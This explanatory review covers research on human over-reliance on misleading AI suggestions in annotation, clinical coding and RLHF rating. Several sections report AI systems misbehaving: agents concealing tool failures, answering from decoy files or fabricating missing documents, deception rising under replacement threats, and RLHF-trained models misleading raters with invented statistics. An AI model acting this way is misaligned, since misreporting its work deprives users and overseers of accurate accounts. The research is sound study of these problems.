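# How people respond when an AI teammate's suggestions mislead them

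## What counts as being misled by an AI suggestion, and how it is measured

Many people now make decisions with the help of an AI system's suggestions. A doctor reads a proposed diagnosis, or a clerk checks a figure that software has copied from a table. The person makes the final decision and can accept or reject the suggestion. A suggestion is misleading when it is wrong but seems right, whatever the cause. Researchers study whether people notice such suggestions, how much accuracy they lose by following them, and whether their trust in the system falls and later returns.

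*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a conversation in which an AI adviser misled a participant. The participant had answered a two-option reasoning question correctly and then discussed it by text message with the adviser, a large language model (the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). The adviser had argued for the right answer in all four of their earlier conversations, but this time it argued for the wrong one, and the participant switched. The questions were easy to second-guess. One asked what happens to the water level of a swimming pool when someone in a floating canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. (The level falls.) In the first experiment, the researchers instructed the model to be casual and concise, to build rapport, and to lie where a lie would help. Participants did not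 see these instructions. They could judge the adviser only by its messages and its track record, meaning the right and wrong answers they had seen it give earlier.

### Four causes of misleading advice

That adviser was wrong because someone had told it to be. Most wrong suggestions are probably plain errors, meaning mistakes that nobody intended. For example, a system might pick up the figure for 2019 when the user wanted 2020, or state something false.

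Overstated confidence makes an error harder to catch. An adviser has calibrated confidence when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. A wrong answer given with high confidence is confidently incorrect. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models present invented content in the same fluent and often assured wording as correct content. They argue that users can come to mistake polish for reliability.

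An AI that pushes wrong answers because of instruction, training or tampering is a deceitful suggester, as opposed to one that merely errs. A developer or experimenter can deliberately instruct or train the system to push wrong answers. Training can also do this by accident, if it rewards answers that people like over answers that are right. An outsider might tamper with the system by planting text that changes its advice in a web page it reads while working. The user and the company running the system may both be unaware of the tampering.

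Accidental errors and sabotage look much the same to the user. A wrong digit looks identical whether the system misread a table or a saboteur arranged the mistake, and the evidence that would separate the two (the system's instructions, training and logs) is normally out of the user's sight. Repeated mistakes don't settle the question, since a weak system and a hostile one can both be wrong five times in a row. When asked afterwards, participants in the study by Jones and colleagues rated accidental error and deliberate instruction as about equally likely. The cause still affects how much damage follows, because accidental errors occur where the task is hard, while a saboteur can choose the cases where a mistake does the most harm.

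### Agents that mislead without being told to

A deceitful suggester in the sense above has to be made deceitful by a person or a training process. Recent work suggests that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search and file access, may also deceive without being told to. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, borrowed an idea from the study of organisations, where subordinates sometimes hide bad news from their superiors. They gave agents built on 11 language models 200 tasks in which something ordinary had gone wrong, such as a broken file-reading tool or a request for a document that did not exist. No instruction encouraged the agents to lie.

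When the file reader was broken, the agent built on the model Kimi-k2 answered without reporting the failure in 97.5% of cases. The lowest rate was 27.5%, for GPT-4.1. In other tasks, a readable decoy file with a similar name sat next to the unreadable one, and GLM-4.5 answered from the decoy without disclosing it 90% of the time. Some agents wrote a fake version of a missing document, saved it, and presented it as the download. Prompts meant to discourage these behaviors reduced them only a little.

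Guo and colleagues define upward deception formally. Let *g* be the user's goal, *τ* the full record of what the agent did, and *R* its final report. A function Φ returns 1 if the task looks successful and 0 if it looks failed. Upward deception occurs when Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*), meaning the report indicates success but the record shows failure. The user sees only *R*. The definition ignores intent, which makes measurement easier but groups an agent that glossed over an error message with one that never took the message into account.

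*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines deception more narrowly. It gives the agent the relevant facts, such as an explicit message that a file does not exist, and counts a case as deception only if the agent's words or actions misrepresent those facts. Each of its 1,532 task pairs has a neutral version and a version that adds an inducement, such as a warning that a missed deadline may lead to the agent's replacement, or a checking process that looks only at whether the attachments are complete. In neutral tool-use tasks, the nine models tested, most of them from 2026, deceived in 2% to 24% of cases. Deception was more common in long workflows, where neutral rates ranged from 1.5% to 58% and every model reached at least 47% with an inducement. Grok 4.5 rose from 3% to 99.6%. Another language model graded the transcripts, and its verdicts matched those of human volunteers on 97%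 of a sample of 100.

So an honest user with a benign request can still receive a misleading report, and a low rate of misleading reports without pressure does not reliably predict the rate under pressure. But neither study had people read the reports and decide whether to believe them.

### Trust, reliance and the two-answer design

Trust is how dependable a person believes the AI to be. Researchers measure it with ratings or infer it from behaviour. Reliance is what the person does with a suggestion, such as accepting it, switching to it or staking money on it. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but not always. Someone short of time may follow a system they don't much trust, and someone may rate a system highly mainly because it agrees with them. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust ratings do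 not show whether people rely on an AI in the right cases.

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means refusing it when it is right. Research on data labelling calls these errors undercorrection and overcorrection. They arise in pre-annotation, where an AI proposes a label and a human annotator checks it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed annotators tables from company reports with prompts such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong labels that the annotator accepts, and the overcorrection rate is the share of correct labels that the annotator rejects.

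An undercorrection rate has a limitation that is easy to overlook. The annotator sees the AI's label from the start, so an accepted error may be one that the annotator would have made anyway. To find out what the AI added, researchers need either a comparison group working without it or a record of what each person thought beforehand. Most experiments choose the record. The person answers a question, sees the advice, and answers again. Psychologists who study advice call this arrangement a judge–advisor system, the judge being whoever makes the final decision, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four outcomes that can follow when the person's first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

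| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |

If the person and the AI initially agree, an unchanged answer does not show whether the person weighed the advice or ignored it. An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of their 22 studies, counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person was wrong to begin with. Rates from studies using different conventions are therefore not directly comparable.

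Even when people switch answers, the advice is not always the cause, since people who were guessing may guess again. Jones and colleagues correct for this by estimating the chance of a spontaneous switch as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate falls from one half for someone with no confidence to zero for someone who is certain. The two-answer design may also somewhat understate how often people are misled at work, because it makes them think before they see the advice. Many workers do not do this when a label is already on the screen.

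Repeating the same design over several rounds can show how participants' responses change. After the second answer, the experimenter may reveal the correct one (ground-truth feedback), so that the participant can update their view of the adviser. If the misleading advice later stops, the experimenter can look for recovery, meaning a return of trust, reliance or accuracy towards its earlier level. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow reliance over time in this way.

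### Two older expectations

Well before chatbots, researchers had found that people rely on machines both too much and too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Much of the early work on it concerned pilots and cockpit systems, and the concern later spread to hospitals and other places where people supervise equipment that is usually right. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the wider framework to a 1997 typology by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who called excessive use of automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse".

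Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to abandon a machine after seeing it err. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Their participants avoided a forecasting algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when it had outperformed the human alternative. Beck and colleagues summarise this literature as showing that a machine's failures weigh more heavily in people's judgement than its successes.

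The two findings are compatible, since someone might accept nearly every suggestion until the first glaring mistake and almost none afterwards. But they predict different responses when an AI teammate starts to mislead someone. Automation bias predicts that undercorrection will stay high, whereas algorithm aversion predicts that reliance will fall sharply, leading to overcorrection.

### What the errors cost

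Which of these mistakes is worse depends on how often the AI is right. Take the yes-or-no checking of labels. Let *p* be the share of labels that are correct, *o* the overcorrection rate and *u* the undercorrection rate. The annotator judges a label properly by keeping a correct one or rejecting a wrong one, so

Accuracy = *p*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*).

Suppose an annotator rejects 5% of correct labels and accepts half of the wrong ones (*o* = 0.05, *u* = 0.5). Out of 100 labels from an AI that is right 80% of the time, 80 are correct and the annotator keeps 76 of them. The annotator also catches 10 of the 20 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 86%. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, the annotator keeps 38 of the 40 correct labels and catches 30 of the 60 wrong ones, and accuracy drops to 68%. An annotator who would score 75% working alone therefore gains 11 points with the better AI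 and loses 7 with the worse one, even though their error rates are the same in both cases. They break even with an AI that is right about 56% of the time.

This accuracy is how often annotators correctly judge whether the suggested label is right. When there are more than two possible labels, an annotator who correctly answers "no" has not supplied the right one, so the finished data may be less accurate than this score.

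The formula also shows why the rate at which people follow an AI is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they use its advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case equivalent to an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The person scores 100% if they override the AI exactly when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds this into a formal definition that separates following an AI too much or too little from failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

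A rise in accuracy can mislead in a similar way. If the AI is right more than half the time, an annotator who accepts its labels at random will do better by accepting more of them. With *p* = 0.8, accepting 50% of labels at random yields 50% accuracy, and accepting 90% yields 74%. Schoeffer and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, make the general point that blindly following an AI more often can raise accuracy without any improvement in spotting its errors.

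The worked example held *o* and *u* fixed while the AI got worse, but real people may not behave like that. Suppose the annotator becomes more suspicious of all the AI's suggestions, so that overcorrection rises from 5% to 20% and undercorrection falls from 50% to 30%. This raises accuracy from 68% to 74% when the AI is right 40% of the time, but lowers it from 86% to 78% when the AI is right 80% of the time.

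## Annotators checking AI labels with planted errors

Beck and colleagues tested whether an AI's early mistakes make annotators more suspicious of its later labels. In September 2025 they reported an experiment in which 2,784 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) each checked ten emissions figures from company reports. The figures were labeled on screen as an AI's work, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. This setup, called a Wizard of Oz study, let the team decide which labels would be wrong and how.

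Companies sort their greenhouse gas emissions into direct emissions (Scope 1), emissions from purchased electricity (Scope 2) and other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel (Scope 3). Each planted error imitated a mistake that language models had made on similar tables. Some labels contained a garbled or invented number. Others gave a real figure from the table, but for the wrong year or scope. The rest broke one of the task's rules, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company. These rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Experts had already worked out the right answers, so the researchers could score every judgement.

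The researchers varied three things and randomly assigned annotators to the eight combinations. The first three labels were either all correct or all incorrect. Annotators who marked a label as wrong either had to type in the correct value or could move on. Half the annotators could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone saw the same three tables first, then the other seven in random order. Only those seven counted towards the scores. The first three were part of the treatment, and scoring them would have compared people on different tests, because overcorrecting is impossible when every label is wrong and undercorrecting is impossible when every label is right. Four of the seven scored labels were wrong, so accepting every label would have earned a score of 43%, and rejecting every label 57%. Annotators averaged about 67%.

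### Which errors they caught

Annotators caught 82% of digit errors and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of errors that they needed to know the rules to catch. An annotator can catch a wrong digit by comparing the label with the table. A figure that breaks a rule does appear in the table, so the same comparison doesn't reveal the error.

Annotators also struggled with the rules when the label was correct. Only 21% correctly accepted the label on a table from BlackBerry. They needed to understand the difference between calculating a company's Scope 2 emissions from the average for the local power grid and calculating them from the particular electricity it has contracted to buy. If the four scored errors were one of each kind, the published figures imply that annotators accepted about a third of the wrong labels and rejected about a third of the correct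 ones, with roughly four-fifths of those rejections on the BlackBerry table alone. Beck and colleagues concede that a different report might have been more informative.

Annotators spent about as long on tables with wrong labels (54 seconds on average) as on tables with correct ones (55 seconds). No group worked without labels, so the experiment cannot show how many of the mistakes were due to them.

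### Three wrong labels at the start

Annotators who began with three wrong labels checked the other seven about as well as those who began with three correct ones. The two groups showed no meaningful difference in accuracy, undercorrection or overcorrection. The result held when the researchers left out people who had given the same answer on all ten screens.

Beck and colleagues offer two explanations. Annotators may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI that a few labels could not shift, or they may have judged each label afresh. The researchers lean towards the view that annotators kept making an effort, because people took longer than expected, some wrote in to say they enjoyed the work, and accuracy varied from table to table, which it would not have done if people had clicked through without reading.

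A simpler possibility is that many annotators did not know the AI had been wrong. Before starting, they went through three instruction screens and two examples, one labeled correctly and one incorrectly. The researchers describe no ground-truth feedback after that, so the AI would have seemed reliable to an annotator who accepted three wrong labels. In the classic work on algorithm aversion, by contrast, participants had watched the algorithm fail.

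Still, most annotators probably noticed something wrong. If they caught the early errors at the average rate for the four kinds, a typical person in the all-wrong group rejected two labels out of three. But they had no confirmation that the labels were wrong, and they may have blamed an apparent error on a confusing table or their own inexperience.

The design would also have weakened any first impression. Most of the seven later labels were wrong, so annotators who began with three correct labels soon saw errors too. The software did not record the order of those seven tables, so the researchers could not separately analyze the fourth screen, where an effect should have been strongest.

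A large, lasting effect looks unlikely. *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral dissertation (Beck, 2025), includes the full regression table for an earlier version of the analysis. For annotators with no bonus and no obligation to type corrections, the estimates are compatible with early errors doing anything from lowering later accuracy by about 2 percentage points to raising it by about 3. The range for undercorrection is wider, from about 5 points lower to 3 points higher. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few unconfirmed errors do not make reliance collapse, but it provides little evidence about errors that people know to be errors.

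### Extra work and extra pay

Having to type in the correct value made annotators reject fewer labels. They accepted more wrong labels but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison (68% against 66%) but did not change in the regression, which adjusts for the annotators' characteristics and the time they took.

That fits poorly with the abstract, where Beck and colleagues stress that the requirement reduced engagement and led people to accept more errors. The abstract of the version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026 has the same emphasis, and neither abstract mentions that accuracy held up. In Beck's earlier regression, overcorrection clearly fell, but the rise in undercorrection was small enough to be due to chance.

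The extra step seems to have discouraged annotators from rejecting labels, whether or not the label was wrong. Some of this was probably laziness. But Beck also noted that annotators spent longer when they had to supply a value, and some may have looked for a better figure, found none, and correctly concluded that the label was right. The researchers suggest that anyone worried about lost corrections could have one group judge the labels and another fix them. That would remove the deterrent, but would probably lead to more needless rejections.

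The bonus made no meaningful difference to any of the measures. It was small and only the top tenth would receive it, so many annotators may not have thought it worth trying for. Some may also have been unable to tell the two kinds of Scope 2 figure apart however hard they tried, in which case more money would not have helped.

### Attitudes towards AI

A week before the task, the researchers surveyed a pool of people about AI and automation with a six-question scale, and 1,230 of the annotators came from that pool. Those with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong labels and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct labels.

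By a rough estimate from Beck's table, people at or above the median in their liking for AI had 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong label than those below it, or about 7 percentage points. They rejected correct labels slightly less often, by between 2 and 3 points, and their accuracy was a little under 3 points lower.

The sceptics did better here partly because the AI was wrong so often. On the figures above, their advantage would vanish once the AI was right about 73% of the time, and above that they would do worse. This assumes that the annotators' error rates would stay the same with a better AI, which they may not. Still, the calculation is a reason not to conclude from this experiment that sceptics make better checkers in general.

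Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors, but the earlier regression table does not support this. In that table, one comparison between ethnic groups shows a larger difference in undercorrection than attitudes do. Speed also shows a larger difference, with the quickest quarter of annotators accepting noticeably more wrong labels than everyone else. The later analysis divided attitudes into quarters instead of halves, which may explain why it found a wider gap between the extremes. Both analyses show only a correlation, because the researchers measured people's attitudes and did not change them. Enthusiasm for AI may therefore go along with some other trait that makes people less careful.

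Every label in the emissions task was attributed to the AI, so it is unclear whether annotators would have caught more errors if they had thought a colleague made them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made that comparison with teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. The teachers reviewed identical student work with deliberately wrong scores, which were attributed to either an AI or a human, and could revise the scores. About 1,300 teachers took part, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When the score was too harsh, the unfairness left after revision was 22% larger if the score was attributed to an AI, but the attribution made no significant difference when the score was too lenient.

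### Clinicians and what the AI left out

Crowdworkers know little about emissions accounting, but *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studied people working in their own field. Its 18 clinicians, most of them senior medical students, had to find each phrase in hospital notes that named a medical concept and link it to the right entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. In the part of the study closest to the emissions task, most of the clinicians worked on notes in which software had already marked some phrases and filled in the entries. About 15% of those entries were wrong.

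The median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong entries unchanged. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software had proposed "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, and ten clinicians accepted it. A button would have shown them the definition. The software also flagged low-confidence entries for some users, but the flags made no noticeable difference, and one user admitted paying them little attention.

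One clinician accepted 8% of the wrong entries and another accepted 58%. Ability did not explain the gap. In an earlier round without filled-in entries, the clinician who later accepted 58% had been more accurate than average for their group, and the one who later accepted 8% had found fewer of the correct annotations than average. Five of the clinicians also saw phrases that the software should not have marked, such as "sister", and on average they kept a third of them.

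Levy and colleagues also found that clinicians who received suggestions marked only 58% of the less obvious phrases that the software had skipped, while those without suggestions marked 74%. Neither undercorrection nor overcorrection captures this difference. Only three people worked without suggestions in this round, so the comparison is weak evidence. But the clinicians who received suggestions also scored an average of 12 percentage points lower than they had in the earlier round, and only one of them improved. All of them said afterwards that the suggestions had made the remaining phrases easier to find.

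The clinicians, like the participants in the emissions task, received feedback only during the tutorial. Levy and colleagues proposed planting errors in real work and alerting people whenever they accepted one. Testing whether such feedback teaches people to distrust a bad adviser would require experiments that provide it.

### Labels with no answer key

Many labelling tasks require interpretation, so their answers aren't simply right or wrong as an emissions figure is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had annotators read excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccination in New York and choose any of 20 themes that applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with conversations from Boston. In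 all, 410 annotators took part.

Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 as a plain list, a list labeled as AI-generated, or pre-highlighted answer buttons. Among unaided annotators, 40% of GPT-4's themes were chosen by a majority, compared with 81% to 87% among those who saw the suggestions. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five annotators chose rose from 8% without help to 38% with the highlights.

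The suggestions changed what the data appeared to show about the community. Unaided annotators found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts. With GPT-4's suggestions, annotators found it in 19, which would make it one of the leading personal motives for vaccination decisions instead of the rarest. Annotators also took longer with the suggestions, though they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality. Afterward, they felt that they understood the task better.

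Without an answer key, we can't be sure whether these people were misled. GPT-4 may have found themes that tired crowdworkers missed, and annotators with suggestions were no more likely to fail the simple comprehension checks. But the study does show that a reviewed label is not an independent human opinion, which matters when researchers use such labels to grade the AI. The study graded GPT-4 by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrongly added and missed themes. The same GPT-4 answers averaged 0.47 when compared with the unaided majority's labels and 0.79 when compared with labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

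### How shared suggestions inflate agreement

When no answer key exists, researchers often judge labels by how far annotators agree, because people who work separately and reach the same answer are probably responding to something real in the text. But annotators who have all seen the same AI suggestion are no longer working separately, so their agreement can rise while their accuracy falls.

Take a yes-or-no label and two annotators who, working alone, are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of items. Now give them suggestions from an AI that is right with probability *p*. If each annotator has overcorrection rate *o* and undercorrection rate *u*, then

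Agreement = *p*[(1 − *o*)² + *o*²] + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *u*)² + *u*²].

Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and each annotator rejects 8% of its correct labels and accepts 68% of its wrong ones. Agreement between annotators rises from 68% to 77%, but accuracy, by the formula given earlier, drops from 80% to 74%. A project manager who saw only the agreement would think the suggestions had helped.

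Taking a majority vote makes the problem worse. Five unaided annotators who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority on 94% of items, because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out. With the shared suggestions, the majority is right on only 75%. If five annotators judged independently at the catch rates from the emissions experiment, voting would reduce the share of digit errors missed from 18% for one person to about 4%. For errors that required knowing the rules, the share missed would rise from 69% to about 82%.

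*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) showed this kind of quality loss well before chatbots. Trained students produced three answer keys for the same 360 sentences, one by correcting another student's analysis and the other two by correcting the output of two different parsers (programs that identify a sentence's grammatical structure). The reviewers had to approve or change the entry for every word, so they could not skip one by accident.

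Both parsers scored 82% against the answer key that started from a student's analysis, but 89% and 88% against keys that started from their own output. Each also scored 2 to 3 points higher against the key that started from the other parser's output, because the two programs made some of the same errors. Where the keys differed, a student who did not know their origins preferred the one made without a parser in 57% to 64% of cases, so the higher scores came from worse answer keys.

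Shared errors also limit the value of a second AI as a check, because two models may agree when they make the same mistake. Schroeder and colleagues found that the themes chosen by GPT-4 and by Llama, a model from a different company, matched each other better than either matched those of the unaided annotators.

One remedy is to show the AI's label only after the annotator has decided. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled text for attributes of the speaker, did this to avoid anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on later judgement. The method kept much of the benefit of having a model. When an expert reviewed items on which the annotators and the model disagreed, the annotators' labels were usually correct, but they had often missed about half of the labels that applied, and the model had found some of the missing ones.

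Hiding the AI's labels slows annotators down. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first reviewed an AI's emotion labels on 40 pieces of text, then labelled text without seeing the AI's answers. Hiding the answers lowered their agreement with the AI only slightly but made the work take about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. The small drop suggests that seeing the AI's answers influenced the annotators only weakly in this case, but two annotators and 40 texts are limited evidence. Agreement with visible answers also cannot show whether those answers were right.

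## Raters judging model answers that are wrong but convincing

Developers use raters' judgments to train chatbots, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). So while an annotator who accepts a wrong label adds one error to a dataset, a rater who approves a chatbot's wrong answer may also teach it to give more answers like that one.

### How approval becomes a training signal

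RLHF has three steps. First, the chatbot answers many prompts, and people rate the answers or choose the better of two. Developers then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, since paying people to judge every answer would cost too much. Finally, the chatbot writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

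In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater approves it and how the reward model scores it. Training directly raises only the score. Correctness usually rises too, because raters tend to prefer correct answers. But raters in a hurry also approve answers that are merely assertive, flattering or long, and a reward model that imitates them will reward those qualities as well.

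Suppose a share *c* of the model's answers are correct, and raters approve a share *a* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then

Approval = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*f*.

If half the answers are correct, and raters approve 70% of correct answers (*a* = 0.7) and 40% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.4), they approve 55% overall. If the model learns to argue better for its wrong answers and *f* rises to 0.65, overall approval increases to 67.5% while accuracy stays the same. The incentive to be right also shrinks, because turning a wrong answer into a correct one raises its chance of approval by *a* − *f*, which falls from 30 percentage points to 5.

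As with majority votes among annotators, raters' separate mistakes largely cancel out, so a reward model mainly learns the mistakes they share.

### Wrong answers before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested raters on answers from versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder that were small even for their time. In the reading task, the model was given a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic puzzles. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on their own inputs. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before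 or after RLHF.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's ratings of arguments about similar passages. The other imitated the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This mimicked the raters, who mostly tried a few simple inputs.

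| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models got hardly any more answers right. With the first reading reward, raters misjudged 58.5% of answers, which is worse than chance.

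Raters spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, but the wrong ones were harder to catch. Reading raters used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540). The untrained reading model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, whereas the trained model argued for one answer throughout and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotations. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, which pushed raters towards testing it instead of reading it. One rater was certain that a program was correct after it passed all four of the rater's tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

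The researchers did not tell the models to deceive, ask for misleading answers, or set a reward intended to produce them. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and the approval of wrong answers rose much less. The researchers also tested a method that looks for flaws by reading a model's internal activity. It had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model's code almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these models. Tests on deliberately sabotaged systems may therefore be a poor guide to systems that became misleading by accident.

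### Could the model have learned to be right?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) criticised the training set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the software had cut the reading passages so short that, in roughly 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model did not see the passage, so it could score how good an argument sounded but could not check it. The model therefore had little chance of raising *c* in the formula above, which left raising *f*.

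Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chat preferences. With the original set-up, they again found that reward rose but accuracy did not. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy but perhaps not all of the original result.

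Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were deliberate, since real raters also lack the time to check long texts. That is true of many raters, but it doesn't explain why the model itself should be unable to read the passage. The critics accept that optimising for human approval can produce misleading models, and say that training on users' feedback has already done so in commercial systems.

The critics did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the cuts were less severe. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more persuasive when it is wrong, and nobody has measured whether this happened. The rater figures are still good evidence that people approve more wrong answers when a model has learned to sound convincing, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

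### What a second AI should show the rater

One way to help raters is to give them an AI assistant that checks the answer. But the assistant can be wrong too, so raters have to judge its output as well as the original answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an assistant's output help. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its confidence score was the share of repeated attempts that reached the same verdict.

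Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and a single unaided rater 75.1%. The researchers concentrated on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Here the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, so people had something to add. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of its output:

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
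|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% accurate | 61.5% accurate |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict alone | Better than unaided | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| Evidence and explanation, no verdict | Better than unaided | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better than unaided | Clearly worse |
| Evidence, explanation and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse |
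| All of these with a confidence score | 84% | Clearly worse |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Seeing the explanation and verdict together helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. The published figures imply that when the verdict was wrong, raters who saw both, along with the evidence, judged only about 45% of sentences correctly, down from 61.5% without help. Nobody had written these explanations to mislead. The confidence score didn't protect raters either, even though it would have been low on these sentences.

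Showing raters only the evidence raised overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. Raters had to draw their own conclusion, and a search that led the AI to the wrong verdict could still find useful quotations. The interface also guaranteed that the quotations were genuine. Jain and colleagues did not test a deceitful suggester, which could still choose genuine quotations that support the wrong verdict.

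When the AI was wrong, raters did worse with its full explanation and verdict than without help, even when they could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy. Practice made the assistant less useful. In a later round, unaided raters had improved to 82.7% accuracy over the whole set. On the difficult sentences, evidence no longer helped, and the full output with its verdict and confidence score lowered accuracy.

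Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, also give a reason for caution about evidence. They told participants that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. In one experiment, reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the other, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. People who already believe an answer may look for support and find it, so their own searches may not have the same effect as quotations presented without a verdict.

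### Help that removes corrections

Two studies from 2026 extended this work to reasoning, factual questions and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had little confidence. When the model's own answer was right, raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. When the model's own answer was wrong, 61% of raters still adopted a suggestion.

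The researchers call this overreliance, but raters who saw the suggestions were no less accurate on those questions than people working alone (24.6% against 19.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). The suggestions failed to help the raters rather than misled them. Unaided raters got so few of these questions right that accuracy had little room to fall.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of questions and did find a loss of accuracy. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer in each group of three. On questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups shown three possible answers from Sonnet. When Gemini instead split the question into parts and filled in many of the answers, accuracy fell from 36.2%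 to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong.

This hardly showed in overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the split questions, because help also made raters right more often where the model was right. Shi and colleagues had shuffled the three answers and hidden the model's confidence. But when the model's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, raters who chose from the list still picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. The comparison between aided and unaided groups was observational, so some of the difference may have other causes.

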